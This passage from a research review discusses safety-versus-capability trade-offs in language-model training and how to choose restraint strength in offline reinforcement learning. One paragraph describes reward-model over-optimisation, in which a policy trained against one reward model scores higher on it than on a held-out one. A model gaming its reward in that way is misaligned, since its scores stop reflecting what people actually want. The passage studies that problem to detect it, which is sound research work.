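Maximising safety raises capability by 0.5 when the cosine is positive and lowers it by 0.5 when the cosine is negative. In both cases, holding capability fixed reduces the safety gain by only 13%.

Young's tax rate, the squared cosine, is 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a tax from a bonus. For the same reason, the theory's first prediction, that the loss on each task will be proportional to the tax rate, would be wrong for every task with a positive cosine. The unsquared cosine gives the right sign for training that maximises safety, much as the product of the gradients does in SAVeR².

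Even the unsquared cosine doesn't determine the sign of the effect, because the sign also depends on which shift the training produces. With a cosine of −0.5, one shift raises both safety and capability by 0.5. The sign also depends on the baseline. With a cosine of +0.5, maximising safety raises capability compared with the original model, but leaves it lower than if the whole budget had gone to capability, which would have raised it by 1.

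The theory assumes that safety and capability are straight directions in the representation, and that the shift is small, because a large one could rotate those directions. It describes average behaviour over many inputs, so it doesn't cover attacks designed to find the worst case. Young argues that the theory fits earlier results on null-space training and weight averaging, but doesn't count this as evidence, since any theory that allows trade-offs of varying severity would fit them too. The paper makes four new predictions but tests none of them, and no one seems to have published a test since.

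Angles measured before training may also not predict the losses seen so far, because the curve describes the best possible shift and ordinary safety training can do much worse. Xie and colleagues recovered most of the reasoning performance lost to training on short refusals by having the model reword them, without changing the model or the purpose of the training.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives more direct evidence of unnecessary weight changes. Full fine-tuning on short refusals changed most layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. LoRA updates of rank 1, the lowest possible, made the model about as safe and kept its reasoning close to the original level. Most of the damage to reasoning from full fine-tuning therefore came from changes that safety didn't require.

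They also derived a prediction from a simplified linear model. If the rank of an update is higher than the safety task needs, the damage to an older skill is roughly proportional to

excess rank / number of dimensions the older skill uses.

Low-rank safety training should therefore protect a complex skill such as reasoning better than a simpler one. In a test on an ordinary chat model, where the skill to protect was instruction following, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off. This agrees with the prediction, but it is only one comparison.

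### Do larger models pay less?

Young also predicts how the tax changes with a model's width, the number of dimensions in its representation. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features must overlap a little. The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/width, so a typical cosine is about 0.03 at a width of 1,000 and 0.016 at 4,000. These incidental overlaps shrink as models get wider, but intrinsic overlaps remain because they come from the tasks themselves. Young expects arithmetic and translation to have only incidental overlap with safety. He expects persuasive writing and chemistry to have intrinsic overlap, since people can use the same chemical knowledge to make useful or dangerous compounds.

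Random overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so by the same reasoning greater width should also shrink accidental gains. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, their combined incidental harm to performance doesn't fall. To test this properly, one would train models of different widths and track the effect on each task.

The best-known evidence that model size can reverse the sign of the effect comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study of models with up to 52 billion parameters trained on human preferences. When the prompt contained no worked examples, this training lowered the small models' average score on a set of standard language tests and raised that of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models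 scored about the same as before. Models that had first been trained to program in Python showed a similar pattern on programming problems.

But the training data came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison was also with raw models, so the gains include everything the models learned about being helpful. Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training. They trained reward models on helpfulness and harmlessness together and raised the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell even for a model with 52 billion parameters, though by only 1.5%, compared with 7.4% for one with 13 million.

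Later results mostly support the idea that larger size can reduce the loss, but they don't support a threshold above which safety training helps. When Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on short refusals, its score fell by 31 points, although it was far larger than the 13-billion-parameter model that had gained from preference training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, training on short refusals lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 39 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 21.

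The training method can matter more than model size. With Xue and Mirzasoleiman's low-rank updates, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores rose slightly, while the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores fell slightly. Zahraei and colleagues found no significant correlation between size and refusals on sensitive cultural questions across 17 models (correlation of 0.17).

### Choosing the strength by measurement

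Since neither geometry nor size reliably predicts the sign of the effect, developers have to measure it. They can do this most directly by training versions with several strengths of restraint, including none, and plotting their true performance on a held-out sample. Restraint lowers performance if the curve peaks at zero. Otherwise it helps, and the best strength is where the curve peaks. Training length can also serve as the strength of restraint. Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted reasoning against safety after every pass through the data, which shows how much reasoning declined with each gain in safety.

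The sample has to be large enough to show the peak. If people prefer a model's answers to a fixed rival's about half the time, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 1.6 points with 1,000. Many restraints change performance by less than 5 points, which is too little to detect reliably with 100 comparisons.

When human ratings are too expensive to collect at every strength, a second reward model can help. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Such a gap suggests over-optimisation and is a reason to stop earlier or strengthen the KL penalty.

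The held-out reward model can't detect errors that both halves of the data share. Bai and colleagues also found that human preferences between later versions of their models didn't match the reward models' predictions. A held-out reward model can therefore narrow the range of strengths worth trying, but choosing among them still requires some human ratings.

### Choosing when no trials are possible

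When developers can't run trials in offline reinforcement learning, they can use offline policy selection. They train many policies with different settings, estimate each policy's return from the recorded data, and deploy the one with the highest estimate.

The value estimates from training aren't suitable for this. A stronger penalty lowers the estimates, so choosing the highest one would favour the weakest penalty whether or not it gave the best policy. Developers need to evaluate all the policies in the same way. A common method is fitted Q-evaluation, which keeps the policy fixed and trains a new value function on the target

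r + γ × Q(s′, the policy's action in s′).

This removes the maximum that makes Q-learning favour overestimates. But the policy's action may still be missing from the data, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on ten simulated tasks, with 256 policies for each. Some policies imitated the data, some imitated it while favouring actions with high estimated values, and some came from D4PG, an unrestricted algorithm. On the hardest tasks, which involved controlling a humanoid body from camera images, D4PG's policies had the highest value estimates from training but performed the worst.

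Fitted Q-evaluation reduced the overestimation. For the two kinds of policy that stayed near the data, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was above 0.9 on most tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low for D4PG and for all the policies taken together. Offline selection can thus be good at choosing between two restrained policies but poor at comparing restrained policies with unrestrained ones, which is the comparison that determines the sign of the effect.

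Other estimators also have problems. Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the variance of these estimates can grow exponentially with the length of a run. If the recorded behaviour has an 80% chance of matching the new policy's choice at each step, only about one run in 70,000 matches for 50 steps in a row. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this problem, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that someone must also choose its settings without trials.

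Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to eliminate the need for trials. Their method, TOReL, trains a group of models of the environment, simulates each candidate policy in them and ranks the policies by median predicted return. The predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true returns on 18 of 28 selection tasks. On ten tasks where the team could compare estimators, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four, and three other estimators on one at most. This is progress, but a user still can't assume the ranking will be informative on a new task.

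Errors in the estimates matter only if they change the ranking. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, used the average estimated value at the end of training to select policies from historical records. These estimates were too low, although overestimates are more common. If all of them had been too low by the same amount, the selection wouldn't have suffered.

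### Why tuning on the test environment flatters a method

Most papers avoid these difficulties by tuning on the environment used for the final test. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most papers in the field report results for the best settings. Picking the best score brings back the optimiser's curse. Suppose researchers test a restraint at ten strengths and it has no effect. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the ten will on average look 3 points better than a single unrestrained run.

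Tuning can also find a setting that really is better for that environment, but a user who can't run trials couldn't have found it. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how well ten algorithms performed when the developer could run only a limited number of trials. No algorithm was consistently best across nine datasets. Three methods that learn a model of the environment and add pessimism had originally been tested only on simulated walking and running robots. On all the other kinds of task, they failed to beat simple imitation at any number of trials.

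A few trials can even make the choice worse. On one Hopper dataset, some policies had lower average returns than the best ones but occasionally produced an exceptionally good run, and the chance of picking one of them rose over the first few trials.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets. For 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, changing the settings affected the score more than changing the random seed. On robot-control and maze tasks, the most influential setting for CQL and for ReBRAC, another conservative method, was one that controls the strength of the restraint. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm tested.

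Tuning every method also changed the ranking. CQL had scored about twice as high as imitation in the original D4RL comparison, but it came last of the ten algorithms on the robot-control and maze tasks, behind imitation. This weakens the evidence that CQL's form of pessimism is better than copying the data. It isn't evidence against CQL's large lead over SAC, because the datasets weren't identical to the earlier ones and none of the ten was an unrestricted value-based learner like SAC.

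Omi and colleagues also tested a way to choose settings without any trials on the new task. For each setting, they used the median value from the best tenth of training runs on other tasks. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that produced the data gets 1. The average of the middle half of the scores was 0.70 with this method, compared with 0.47 with a standard library's default settings. Full tuning reached 0.93, but it relied on scores from the true environment.

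*Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one group of settings for all the walking and running tasks, another for the mazes and a third for the kitchen tasks. This simpler safeguard prevents researchers from choosing a different strength for every dataset after seeing the results. Methods that adapt their pessimism after deployment make the choice later, but they need trials to do so.

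Features of the dataset can also help to choose the algorithm. Omi and colleagues trained a model to predict the three best algorithms from features such as who or what produced the data, how long the runs were and how the returns varied. Its three suggestions included the best algorithm for 63% of datasets from kinds of task it had not been trained on, compared with 47% when the suggestions were always the three algorithms with the best overall averages. The source of the data was the most informative feature.
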